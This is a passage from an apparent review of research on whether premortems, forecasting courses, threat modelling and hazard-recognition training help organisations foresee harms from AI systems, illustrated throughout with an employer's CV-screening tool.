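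With the premortem, teams made significantly fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer overall. The researchers compared each team with itself, which rules out the possibility that better teams happened to get the premortem. The cadets also carried out their plans, so the researchers could measure performance instead of opinions.

However, the cadets saw the results of a bad plan within minutes and suffered them themselves. The employer may not learn for years that its CV tool rejects good applicants, and the applicants suffer most of the harm. A premortem that helps a team avoid harm to itself might do less to prevent harm to people outside the team.

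Field reports are more favourable still, but they are much weaker evidence, because organisations that adopt a method and like it are more likely to write it up than those that drop it. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* credits premortems with greatly improving project teams' ability to identify risks at Savannah River, an American nuclear site.

Some of the premortem's benefit may come from simply having a structured conversation before work starts. *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) tested an "event preview", in which a team discusses the results it wants, what could help or get in the way, and what it will do. In the study, 119 teams of three tried to solve as many puzzles as possible in a fixed time. The preview showed promise for improving performance and communication compared with no preview. Schollaert and colleagues describe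 it as more success-oriented than Klein's premortem. An employer might therefore benefit from a planned discussion even without an imagined disaster, though the study did not compare the two methods.

### Blaming other people

The main objection to premortems is that people who imagine their own failure may explain it in ways that excuse them. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer tested this in *Problems with Premortems*, using a pilot and three main studies with 2,345 online participants in total. They registered their plans for the main studies in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

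| Study | Participants | Paid according to outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Predicting fantasy football results | 708 | Yes |
| Meeting a personal health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Those doing a premortem imagined that the outcome had been bad and gave at least two reasons. Others did a "preparade", in which they imagined success, or a "preflection", in which they imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. Some studies also had a group that did no exercise. Participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction, and reported how confident they were.

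The premortem reduced confidence, as in the earlier experiments, and most clearly when compared with the preparade. But people who did a premortem gave more reasons outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and fewer to do with their skill or effort. They were no more likely to take action to improve their results. The three main studies had roughly 200 to 300 people per group, so a large effect on action would probably have shown up.

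Some of the blame people put on outside causes may have been fair. A basketball prediction often fails because of an injury or a lucky shot, and Gandhi and colleagues recorded whether a cause was outside the person's control, not whether it was wrong. Luck could also explain why people did nothing, since research can't prevent an injury. The difference between the premortem and the preparade also comes partly from the preparade, because people who imagine success tend to give themselves the credit. So the results show that people named different kinds of reasons, but don't show that the reasons became less accurate.

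A deployer doing a premortem may list only other people's mistakes. After a premortem on the CV tool, the head of personnel might write that the vendor trained it on biased data, that recruiters ignored the instructions and that applicants stuffed their CVs with keywords. All three could happen and are worth writing down. But the employer chose the vendor, set the cut-off score and decided how many CVs each recruiter has to read in a day. If the list leaves out those decisions, the employer is unlikely to consider changing them.

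One remedy would be to ask, for each outside cause on the list, what the employer could have done about it. Biased training data then becomes a failure to ask the vendor how the tool scores people with career gaps, and recruiters ignoring the instructions becomes a failure to give them enough time. Klein's last step, in which the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan, allows this but does not require it. The remedy is untested, and participants in these studies did not act more even when the researchers gave them an opportunity.

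The participants were also individuals thinking about their own predictions and goals, whereas Klein designed the premortem for teams. In a team, a colleague might point out that the head of personnel set the cut-off herself, or everyone might agree to blame an absent vendor. The work is in the Academy of Management's proceedings as Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022). No later experiment appears to have repeated it with workplace teams.

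### Premortems on AI

Several organisations have recommended or used premortems for AI without testing them. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) proposes them for foreseeing worst-case scenarios and likens them to military wargames. Brookings' *Imagining failure to attain success* describes how a task force used the approach to guide its work on generative AI in education. It also warns that people tend to expect future problems to resemble past ones, that educators' enthusiasm for technology makes failure hard to imagine, and that governments and schools may still choose to do nothing about the risks they find.

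No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a premortem helps people foresee what an AI model might do. In the closest study, Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with reasons generated by GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. The comparison was qualitative and covered a single plan. It bears on whether a model could contribute to a premortem, but not on whether the exercise helps people foresee a model's behavior.

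Such an experiment would have to deal with an ambiguity in the word "failure". Klein's examples of failure include a chief executive's retirement, slow laptops and a missed deadline for a business case, all of which hurt the project. A CV-screening tool can succeed as a project, by saving recruiters hundreds of hours, while unfairly rejecting parents who return to work. If the leader says only that the project has failed, the team may write about cost overruns and staff who refused to use the software. The leader would probably do better to say that the tool worked as promised and seriously harmed some applicants. The Brookings task force similarly asked how AI could harm children's learning and development.

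Keeping a record poses another problem. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems on US government strategy, feared that the results would leak to the press or Congress, or that participants would use the exercise to weaken a plan. They therefore ran premortems "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". An impact assessment, however, is documented. The employer could record the harms and planned safeguards without naming the people who raised the harms, but staff may still withhold concerns if they expect a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer to read the list.

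## Forecasting training scored against real events

A premortem can lengthen the employer's list of possible harms, but it does not show how likely each one is. Forecasting courses teach people to estimate probabilities. Chang and colleagues tested one that took less than an hour, scoring people's forecasts against hundreds of real events. In each of four years, people who took the course had Brier scores 6 to 12% better than those of people who did not. (The paper's summary gives 6 to 11%, but its second-year results show 12%.) The events were political and economic, so the results apply to AI harms only by analogy.

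### The tournament

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, ran the training experiment on volunteers it recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and blogs. About two thirds of them had postgraduate education, and 83% were men.

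Each season lasted roughly nine months and included 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, gave a probability for each and could revise it until the question closed. They could see their scores and rank throughout. The project paid them up to $250 for taking part, whatever their accuracy.

The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to take the course or not. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results from the first two years, including those for people who worked in teams. Chang and colleagues cover all four years for people who forecast individually.

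### What the course covered

In the first year, the project tested two versions of the training. One taught probability, including how to use past frequencies, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. The other taught people to build scenarios, challenge their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases. The project merged the two in the second year, and by the third the course taught ten principles under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW.

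| Principle | What the forecaster does |
|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Finds out how often similar events have happened |
| Hunt for information | Looks for the evidence that bears on the question |
| Adjust | Revises the forecast when new evidence justifies it |
| Mathematical models | Uses statistical models where they exist |
| Post-mortem | Reviews past forecasts to learn from them |
| Select | Decides which questions deserve the most effort |
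| Know the power players | Considers who can decide the outcome and what they want |
| Norms | Considers the rules and habits of the institutions involved |
| Other perspectives | Looks for views that differ from the forecaster's own |
| Wildcards | Allows for accidents and surprises |

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used for each forecast. Only the comparison classes principle was significantly linked to better scores, but they ticked it for only 580 of about 6,700 explanations. The four political principles (the KNOW part) showed no benefit as a group. These are only correlations. Past frequencies may be easiest to find for easy questions, which could explain the link between comparison classes and better scores. Forecasts with a post-mortem scored worse, probably because people review their reasoning after a mistake.

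The scenario version resembles the structured foresight exercises that some AI workshops use. Among people working alone, it improved scores about as much as the probability version did. In a larger sample that included teams, Mellers and colleagues found that it helped, but less than the probability version.

### Working from a base rate

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a comparison class. Chang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the US intelligence judgement, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. At the time, eight of 194 countries (4%) had or were suspected of having nuclear weapons. Including chemical and biological weapons brings the count to 26 countries (13%). Among the 18 countries of the Middle East, the figure was three (17%).

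The choice of class changes the starting point, but all three figures are far below the near-certainty that policymakers took from the intelligence reports. The forecaster then adjusts for what is known about the case:

new odds = starting odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

A probability of 17% means odds of about 3 to 15, or 0.2. Suppose a country obstructs inspectors, and that obstruction is three times as likely if it has the weapons as if it doesn't (an invented figure). The odds rise to 0.6, which is a probability of about 38%. To raise the probability from 17% to 95%, the evidence would have to be about 95 times as likely if the country had the weapons as if it didn't.

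Good reasoning can still produce a bad score. In September 2011, the tournament's organizers asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, where 2 is the worst possible score, and untrained individuals scored 1.31. Evaluators therefore have to judge a course over many questions, and an employer that makes three forecasts a year will learn little from their outcomes.

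### Results by year

The scores below use Brier's original scale, on which always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Year | Untrained (people) | Trained (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability version | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1, scenario version | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
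| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of 54% would score about 0.42, and one who gave it 56% would score about 0.38. The gains look larger relative to the differences between forecasters, at about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations.

These results exclude anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer in a season. That could bias the comparison if the course affected who kept going, and trained people did attempt fewer questions in the first year. But Mellers and colleagues included nearly everyone in their analysis of that year and still found a clear benefit.

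The four years of results do not show that the effect of one hour of training lasts four years. The project revised the course each season, and people who returned stayed in the same group. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trained group had to complete the training to take part, so returning members probably took a new version every year. In at least the first two years, they could also reopen the material whenever they liked.

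Newcomers' results are a better guide to the effect of a single course than returning forecasters' results. Newcomers' scores improved by 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth, but none of these gains was statistically significant on its own. Returning forecasters improved by 13% in the second year and 9% in the third, and both gains were significant. A rough pooling of the newcomers' published averages suggests a real benefit, but a more recent analysis found none.

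Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared 214 trained newcomers from the last three seasons with 199 untrained ones. The two groups were almost equally accurate, averaging −0.12 and −0.13 on a standardised scale. The comparison used a different scoring method from Chang and colleagues and included only forecasters who had explained their reasoning in writing, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. The best evidence that a single session works therefore comes from the first season, when everyone was new. Karvetski and colleagues left that season out of this comparison.

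The course did change how newcomers explained their forecasts. They wrote more (42.5 words on average, compared with 29), and a language model rated their explanations higher on statistical reasoning and use of facts, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Similarly, after a course on AI risk, an employer's head of personnel could easily write an assessment that cites more data and looks more professional without giving better probabilities.

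### More effort or better judgement?

There is little sign from their total effort that trained people simply worked harder. They made slightly fewer forecasts than the control group in every year and reported spending 3.7 hours a week, compared with the control group's 4.1.

Trained people returned to the same question more often than untrained people. In the first year, they made 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for untrained people. By the third year, they made 4.27, compared with 1.90. This could improve scores without any improvement in judgement, because the tournament averaged each person's score over all the days after their first forecast. Someone who updated a forecast in response to fresh news would score better on every remaining day.

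Chang and colleagues estimated how much of the benefit came from these extra forecasts. In the first year, they accounted for 0.02 points of a total gap of about 0.12 on a standardised scale. The estimate was similar in the third year, and the contribution was not significant in the other two. In the third year, trained people had their largest lead in the number of forecasts per question but their smallest lead in accuracy, which is hard to explain if frequent updating was the main cause of the benefit.

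First-week forecasts offer another check because updating affects them less. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, Mellers and colleagues found that untrained individuals scored 0.44 in the first week of the first year, while those with probability training scored 0.40. In the second year, the scores were 0.46 and 0.42, although the first-week benefit was not significant once teams were included. In both years, training still predicted accuracy after the researchers accounted for when people first answered and how often they updated.

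Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the benefit to smaller updates and 17% to more frequent ones, though the margin of error for the 17% includes zero. People who made small updates tended to have better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Telling people to make smaller updates would not help, because accuracy got worse when the researchers shrank everyone's updates in a simulation.

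*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyses the first two years of data, estimating each person's underlying ability from their answers and controlling for other variables that could affect scores. In the best-fitting models, the effects of training and teamwork shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. If the control variables include behaviour that the course changed, controlling for them would hide part of its real effect. Even so, the estimated benefit clearly depends on how researchers analyse the data.

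These papers also include no independent replication. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later review, repeats the 6 to 11% range but describes the same tournament.

### Practice, ability and teamwork

People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate in all four years, though the link was much weaker in the last two. People chose how often to forecast, so part of the link may reflect motivation. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself improve accuracy. In the second year, untrained people scored 0.39 on average, whether they were new or returning.

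People who did better on tests of numeracy and reasoning made better forecasts, but after the first year there was no sign that the course helped them more or less than it helped others. This is encouraging for an employer that cannot choose its risk assessors by test score. Training, practice, ability and motivation together explained only 10 to 20% of the differences between forecasters.

Working in a team may help more than taking a course. In the second year, midway through the period a question was open, trained individuals scored 0.36 and teams without forecasting training scored 0.32 (lower is better). Those teams had received guidance on sharing information and criticising each other's reasoning, so an employer could not expect the same result from grouping five people without it.

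Practised forecasters do not have to be specialists in a subject to forecast it well. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that a group of experienced forecasters without specialist knowledge appears to have beaten infectious disease modellers on several questions about the pandemic.

### Calibration and feedback

The Brier score combines two skills. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Mellers and colleagues separate them as follows:

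Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Variability reflects how hard the questions are, and the forecaster can't change it.

If 30 of 100 employers will find that their CV tool marks applicants down for career gaps, a forecaster who gives every employer a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which tools to check. A second forecaster gives a 60% chance to 40 employers, 24 of whom find the problem, and a 10% chance to the other 60, 6 of whom find it. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated and far more useful. On the Brier scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.15.

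The course improved both skills in both years that Mellers and colleagues studied. Most forecasters were still somewhat overconfident, especially when they claimed certainty. When forecasters gave a probability of 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

Calibration seems to depend heavily on feedback. In their review of earlier research, Chang and colleagues conclude that just telling people about biases is the least effective kind of training, and that several studies improved calibration by showing people how their probability judgements had turned out. Weather forecasters, who get such feedback constantly, are very well calibrated.

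An employer gets much less feedback on forecasts. Suppose the head of personnel makes five forecasts of 80% in a year, but events she rates at 80% happen only 60% of the time. She would still have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least four of the five happen, and could then reasonably conclude that her judgement was fine.

AI might partly make up for the lack of outcomes by assessing forecasters' reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model check more than 55,000 explanations from the tournament for 60 patterns, such as use of base rates and oversimplification. They combined the results into a single score, which had a correlation with accuracy of 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for a forecaster's results over a season (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was nearly as strong in a separate, more recent set of forecasts.

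The model's scores predicted the accuracy of single forecasts better than human ratings did (0.23 versus 0.07) on a subset of the tournament data rated by both. The human raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. A manager reviewing a risk assessment could make the same mistake. The model was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones, so its scores might help flag assessments that need more work. But the study used explanations that people had already written and did not test whether such ratings help anyone improve.

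### A scoreable question about the CV tool

A tournament-style question about career gaps needs a deadline and a clear way to decide the answer. The employer could ask:

> Among qualified applicants whose CVs the tool scores between 1 March and 31 August, will the share it passes to a recruiter be at least ten percentage points lower for those with a career gap of at least a year than for the rest?

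Someone has to decide who is qualified, ideally a recruiter who has not seen the scores. The employer should also set a minimum number of applicants for each group, because a ten-point gap among twenty people could easily be due to chance. A company with 200 staff may not reach a sensible minimum in six months. It could extend the deadline or ask the vendor to combine data from several customers.

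The next problem is finding a base rate. Public incident databases are a poor source because they don't record how many tools are in use. Dozens of recorded hiring incidents could mean that most tools fail or that hardly any do. The vendor's own test results would be a better source, if the vendor will share them.

Suppose the vendor tested the tool at 20 employers and found such a gap at six. The starting probability is then 30%, provided the vendor has not left out the worst cases. The employer then runs the tool on last year's applications and finds lower scores for people with career gaps. If that result is twice as likely when the problem is real as when it is not, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.86, and the probability rises to about 46%. These numbers are invented, but the course taught these steps.

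The tournament's conditional questions also offer a way to handle warnings that prevent the harm they predict. For these questions, forecasters estimated how likely an outcome was under each of two circumstances. The head of personnel could give one probability of harm for the tool as delivered and another for the tool after the vendor adjusts its scoring. If the vendor makes the change, only her second forecast is scored, and her original warning is not counted as a false alarm.

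### Thinking of the question

The head of personnel could do all of this well and still overlook applicants whose foreign qualifications the tool doesn't recognise. In the tournament, US intelligence agencies had already chosen the questions, and the course's advice on selecting questions was about which of them to spend effort on. An employer has to write the questions, and the tournament provides no evidence that trained people would write better ones.

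Some of the course might help people find new questions. The scenario version encouraged them to imagine more possible futures, and the wildcards principle told them to allow for surprises. But the researchers scored only the probabilities people gave to questions supplied by others. Ticking the wildcards principle had no significant link to accuracy on those questions, though a habit of imagining surprises could still help people think of others.

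For now, the employer would have to combine methods that researchers have tested separately. It could use a premortem or Empathy Mapping to find possible harms, turn the most serious into questions with deadlines, and estimate their probabilities from base rates. To test the combination, researchers would have to ask trained and untrained people to write their own questions about the same newly deployed system, and later score both the questions and the probabilities against the harms known by then.

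## Hazard-spotting training scored against known hazards

To test whether training helps people find risks for themselves, researchers need a reference list of the risks present. In software security and construction, specialists can make one by examining the same design or building site as the trainees. Researchers can then measure recall and precision, which they have mostly been unable to do in studies of AI harms. But the trainees in these studies looked for security threats and physical dangers, so their results apply to the employer's CV tool only by analogy.

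### Students looking for security threats

Microsoft developed STRIDE to help people find security threats in a software design. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, shown here with invented examples for the CV tool.

| Kind of threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone applies under another person's name |
| Tampering | An intruder changes applicants' scores |
| Repudiation | A recruiter denies having moved the cut-off, and no log proves otherwise |
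| Information disclosure | Applicants' CVs leak |
| Denial of service | Thousands of fake applications overload the tool |
| Elevation of privilege | An applicant gains a recruiter's access rights |

In every example, someone abuses the system. STRIDE has no category for a tool that works as designed but gives lower scores to people with career gaps.

The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves between users, programs and databases, then works out which kinds of threat apply to each part. A catalogue lists specific threats of each kind to consider.

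Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, studied 57 master's students in computer science over three years. The students had seven and a half hours of lectures and worked in small teams to analyse a newspaper publisher's system for producing and selling digital editions. They started the analysis in a four-hour lab and had about ten days to finish it. In the first two years, two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied, then checked the teams' reports separately. The experts disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed, far less than the raters in the Farsight experiment did.

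In those two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Precision averaged 81% and recall 36%. One team found 53 of 55 threats, which raised the average recall considerably, while half the teams found a quarter or fewer. Each correct threat took about half an hour of one person's time, not counting the write-up.

The students missed most of the threats even though the catalogue listed them. Scandariato and colleagues suspected that its length overwhelmed the teams, since it gave 16 threats for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service. A vendor's form with a hundred questions could also overwhelm a head of personnel.

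Recall in this study is the share of the catalogue's threats that the students reported. Students lost no recall for overlooking a threat that the catalogue left out, and a threat they reported counted as correct only if it matched a catalogue entry. The study therefore can't show whether the students would have noticed unlisted dangers.

The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, rating the steps as easy or of normal difficulty. Teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to identify more of them, but spending more hours was not associated with identifying more. Employers therefore have reason not to assume that an assessment is complete because the team found it easy.

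There was no untrained group, so these figures don't show how much the course helped. There is a hint of its effect from the third year, when four teams wrote requirements for logins and access rights both before and after using STRIDE. At first, every team assumed that the system had some way of checking users' identities. Afterwards, they asked how customers could tell the real service from a scam, and called for hard-to-guess passwords and sessions that expire. But by then the teams had also spent many more hours studying the system, which might have been enough to improve their requirements.

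### Lists with more errors than threats

Two later experiments used shorter training and a smaller system, which monitors homes for problems such as smoke. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018), 110 students used one of two versions of STRIDE, checking either each component separately or pairs of components that exchange data. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students.

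| Study and version | Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1–2 | 7.5 hours of lectures | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | 7.5 hours of lectures | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, single components | 4 hours of lectures | about 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, pairs | 4 hours of lectures | about 60% | 49% |
| Mbaka and Tuma, single components | Videos and reading | 40% | Not measured |
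| Mbaka and Tuma, pairs | Videos and reading | 43% | Not measured |

Students in Tuma and Scandariato's study found significantly more of the threats when they checked one component at a time than when they checked pairs of components, with no loss of precision. Both methods cover the same six kinds of threat, but checking pairs involves a longer and more complicated chart. A simpler prompt may therefore help beginners more than a thorough one.

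Most of the entries that teams submitted in Mbaka and Tuma's experiment were wrong. Teams checking single components submitted about 17 entries on average, of which 5 were correct. The head of personnel would have to investigate three or four entries from such a list to find each real threat.

Shorter training may have contributed to the low precision, but the experiment can't show that it did. The students also worked mostly in pairs instead of groups of about four, and had about two hours for the task instead of four. Mbaka and Tuma counted an entry as wrong if it lacked a description or a statement of its assumptions, even if the threat was real. One team submitted 63 wrong entries, nearly half of those in its group, largely because it listed kinds of threat without explaining them.

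Incentives affect false alarms too. Mbaka and Tuma graded students only on participation, because students who expect to be graded on their results tend to submit more threats, many of them wrong. An employer that judges a risk assessment by its length could encourage its staff to do the same.

Precision doesn't reflect how much each correct entry matters. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a risk-focused version, in two industrial case studies. People found threats at the same rate with both, but found twice as many high-priority threats with eSTRIDE.

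### Comparing safety-analysis methods

Safety engineers look for ways a system could cause accidents, not for deliberate attacks, which makes their methods somewhat closer to the employer's task. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three of them. Applied to the CV tool, they might work like this:

- **Fault tree analysis** starts with a known failure and works back to its causes. A good applicant's rejection might need both a misread date and a high cut-off score.
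- **Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)** goes through the components and asks how each could fail. The part that reads CVs might misread a date, which would lower the applicant's score.
- **Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** looks at how people and machines control one another, and asks how that control could break down. Recruiters are supposed to catch the tool's mistakes, but they see only applicants with high scores.

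In the STPA example, no component has failed. The method can therefore bring out harms from a tool that works as designed.

The 21 participants were engineering and computing students, most with little experience of safety analysis. Each of three groups of seven used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Participants had a one-hour introductory lecture, two hours of training in each method and two hours for each task, which was to write safety requirements, meaning things the software must or must not do.

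| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of all kinds of requirement | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, but they had no independent reference list of requirements. They divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The shares add up to 100%, so either no two groups wrote the same requirement for the same system, or the total counted duplicates separately. In the second case, three groups with identical and complete lists would each have scored 33%. The 44% for STPA therefore doesn't mean its users missed 56% of what they should have found.

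In the experiment, beginners wrote longer and more varied lists with STPA. They wrote more partly because they worked longer. Per minute, they produced only about 10% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA. The paper reports no false alarms, and each method's results come from three group sessions.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) lists STPA among the techniques that developers of advanced AI could use to assess catastrophic risks. Koessler and Schuett doubt that fault trees are enough on their own, because such risks arise from technical, economic and social factors acting together. The same reasoning applies to the CV tool on a smaller scale, since the harm depends on recruiters' workload as well as the software. The paper reviews the techniques but does not test whether people who use them find more AI risks.

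### Ten sources of energy

Construction provides better evidence on whether prompts help, because researchers measured the same people before and after training. Alex Albert, Matthew Hallowell and colleagues ran the experiments described in the Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition* (2013). They worked from the idea that every physical hazard involves a possible release of energy, and used ten sources of energy as a memory aid:

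| Source | Example of a hazard |
|---|---|
| Gravity | A falling object |
| Motion | A moving vehicle |
| Mechanical | A conveyor belt |
| Electrical | A power line |
| Pressure | A gas cylinder |
| Temperature | A hot surface |
| Chemical | Welding fumes |
| Biological | Contaminated water |
| Radiation | X-rays |
| Sound | Noisy equipment |

Someone who tries to recall "any hazards" may stop after two or three obvious ones. A list of categories gives them ten places to start. ENR's *Book Review* of Hallowell's later work on safety calls this aid the Energy Wheel.

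The researchers built the list into three training methods. The first was a guide for scoring the safety meeting that crews hold before a job. The second was a computer game in which workers explored a virtual building site, named the hazards and their energy sources, and found out what they had missed. The third was a magnetic board with a symbol for each energy source, which crews used to plan the job and could update as they worked.

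Six crews tried each method on real projects. Before each four-hour work period, observers recorded the hazards a crew identified in its meeting. A panel of two safety managers and a researcher then watched the work and recorded the hazards the crew encountered. The score was the number of hazards identified divided by the number encountered. The panel could therefore check the crew's expectations against that day's conditions rather than specialists' guesses about the future.

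### Training crews at different times

A simple before-and-after comparison would have left other explanations open. For example, a crew might improve because a strict new site manager arrived in the same week as the training. The researchers used a multiple-baseline design, in which several groups start training at different times. Each project had three crews and followed this schedule:

| Work periods | Crew 1 | Crew 2 | Crew 3 |
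|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained |
| 7–8 | Trained | Untrained | Untrained |
| 9–10 | Trained | Trained | Untrained |
| 11–16 | Trained | Trained | Trained |

A new manager who arrived in period 7 would probably affect all three crews at once. If each crew improves only when its own training begins, the training is the more likely cause. The schedule also helps rule out practice and the presence of observers as causes, because the untrained crews experience both. Every crew eventually gets the training, so the researchers don't have to withhold something that might prevent an injury.

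The researchers projected each crew's earlier scores forward to estimate how it would have done without training, then compared that estimate with its actual scores after training. The averages below weight each crew equally.

| Method | Hazards identified without training | Hazards identified with training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring safety meetings | 39% | 64% | 25 |
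| Virtual building site | 44% | 74% | 30 |
| Magnetic board, planning only | 52% | 76% | 24 |

All 18 crews improved, by 15 to 44 percentage points. Across the three methods, the average share of hazards they identified rose from 45% to 71%. Crews with the board identified more hazards during the work, before anyone was exposed to them, which brought their average to 82%.

These are large gains, and the staggered schedule makes it hard to attribute them to chance events on site. But they can't be credited entirely to the list of energy sources, because the three methods also included feedback, goals or visual reminders. The crews also kept using the board and the meeting guide while the researchers measured them, so part of the gain may depend on having those aids. The virtual site most resembled a course, and its crews improved at least as much as the others.

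The panel probably knew which crews had started training, and one panel member was on the research team. This could have influenced which remarks in a meeting counted as identifying a hazard.

### False alarms on the building site

The construction researchers did not report how often crews named hazards that weren't there. A crew that ran through all ten energy sources every morning could have raised its recall while naming many hazards that did not apply to the job.

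A second test doesn't settle this, because its scoring formula, as written, counts anything a crew names as a real hazard. Crews looked at photographs of building sites before and after training, and their scores rose by 23 to 52 points. The formula divided the number of hazards a crew named by the total that the crew and an expert panel had named. Suppose the experts list ten hazards and a crew names five of them, for a score of 50%. If the crew adds five imaginary hazards, it has named ten out of fifteen, and its score rises to 67%.

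False alarms may matter less on a building site than in an office. Checking whether a cable is live takes a minute, and the worker who checks it is the one who could get hurt. An employer might need months of data and the vendor's help to find out whether a CV tool disadvantages people with foreign qualifications, so it can investigate far fewer false alarms.

### Prompts do not make every hazard easy to see

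*Empirical measurement and improvement of hazard recognition skill*, a more detailed analysis of three such methods, found that crews were best at recognising gravity, motion, mechanical and electrical hazards before training. They were worst at recognising temperature, chemical, radiation and biological hazards, and these were still the least recognised after training, even though the prompts covered them too.

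Several of the hazards may have been neglected partly because they are hard to see. A worker can watch a load swing from a crane but can't see radiation. Similarly, users of the fictional chatbot Waso named faults on the screen but overlooked how the developer had collected its data. The head of personnel may therefore need examples of how a biased score would show up in her own records, as well as a row labelled "discrimination" on the employer's form.

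Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020), in *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, report that workers still fail to recognise many hazards, and that traditional safety training has not changed this across the construction industry.

The construction results are good evidence that structured prompts can raise recall, at least while people are using them. The STRIDE studies show that trained beginners can miss between a third and two thirds of the threats on a reference list, and that 19% to 60% of a beginner's entries can be wrong. Nobody in those studies did the same task without the method, so the studies can't confirm that prompts raise recall, or show whether the prompts caused the wrong entries or prevented even more of them.

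### From building sites to AI systems

The energy list works partly because physical injuries generally involve contact with some form of energy. A crew that has considered all ten sources has therefore considered, at least briefly, most of the ways the job could hurt someone. AI harms have no such shared mechanism. An applicant might lose a job because of a career gap, or never learn that software rejected her, and neither harm involves contact with energy. The 24 kinds of AI risk that Saeri and colleagues' panel assessed could serve as prompts, but they come from earlier lists and may have the same omissions.

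Building crews also face much the same visible hazards from day to day, such as the gravity hazard on a scaffold. AI harms can be harder to see or entirely new. A tool that scores CVs may treat people unfairly for a year before anyone compares the scores, and a software update can introduce a problem unlike any past incident. Trained people would probably find a smaller share of such harms than the crews did of their hazards, though no study here tests this.

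Privacy is a partial exception, because specialists can examine a design for privacy threats much as they do for security threats. *Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling methodology* (2014) describes three studies of the correctness and completeness of analyses made with LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats. It reports encouraging results overall, with some room for improvement. A reference list is therefore feasible for at least some non-physical harms.

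AI researchers have come close to this kind of scoring. Zhou and colleagues found matches in their AI system's output for 44% of the risks from human workshops, but the workshop risks were themselves predictions. A stricter test could count hazards instead of injuries, as the construction researchers did. Researchers would build a mock CV tool with known faults, such as penalising career gaps and failing to recognise foreign qualifications, then give managers the documents a real buyer receives and ask them to list possible harms. Because the researchers would know how the tool behaves, they could score recall and precision the same day.

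An organisation with three offices could use the schedule from the construction training. Each office would assess a different mock tool every week, and the offices would start training two weeks apart. The tools would have to be about equally difficult, and the scorers should not know which office wrote each list. This test would still miss harms that develop only after people adapt to a system, such as parents no longer applying because they expect a rejection.

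## How long the gains last

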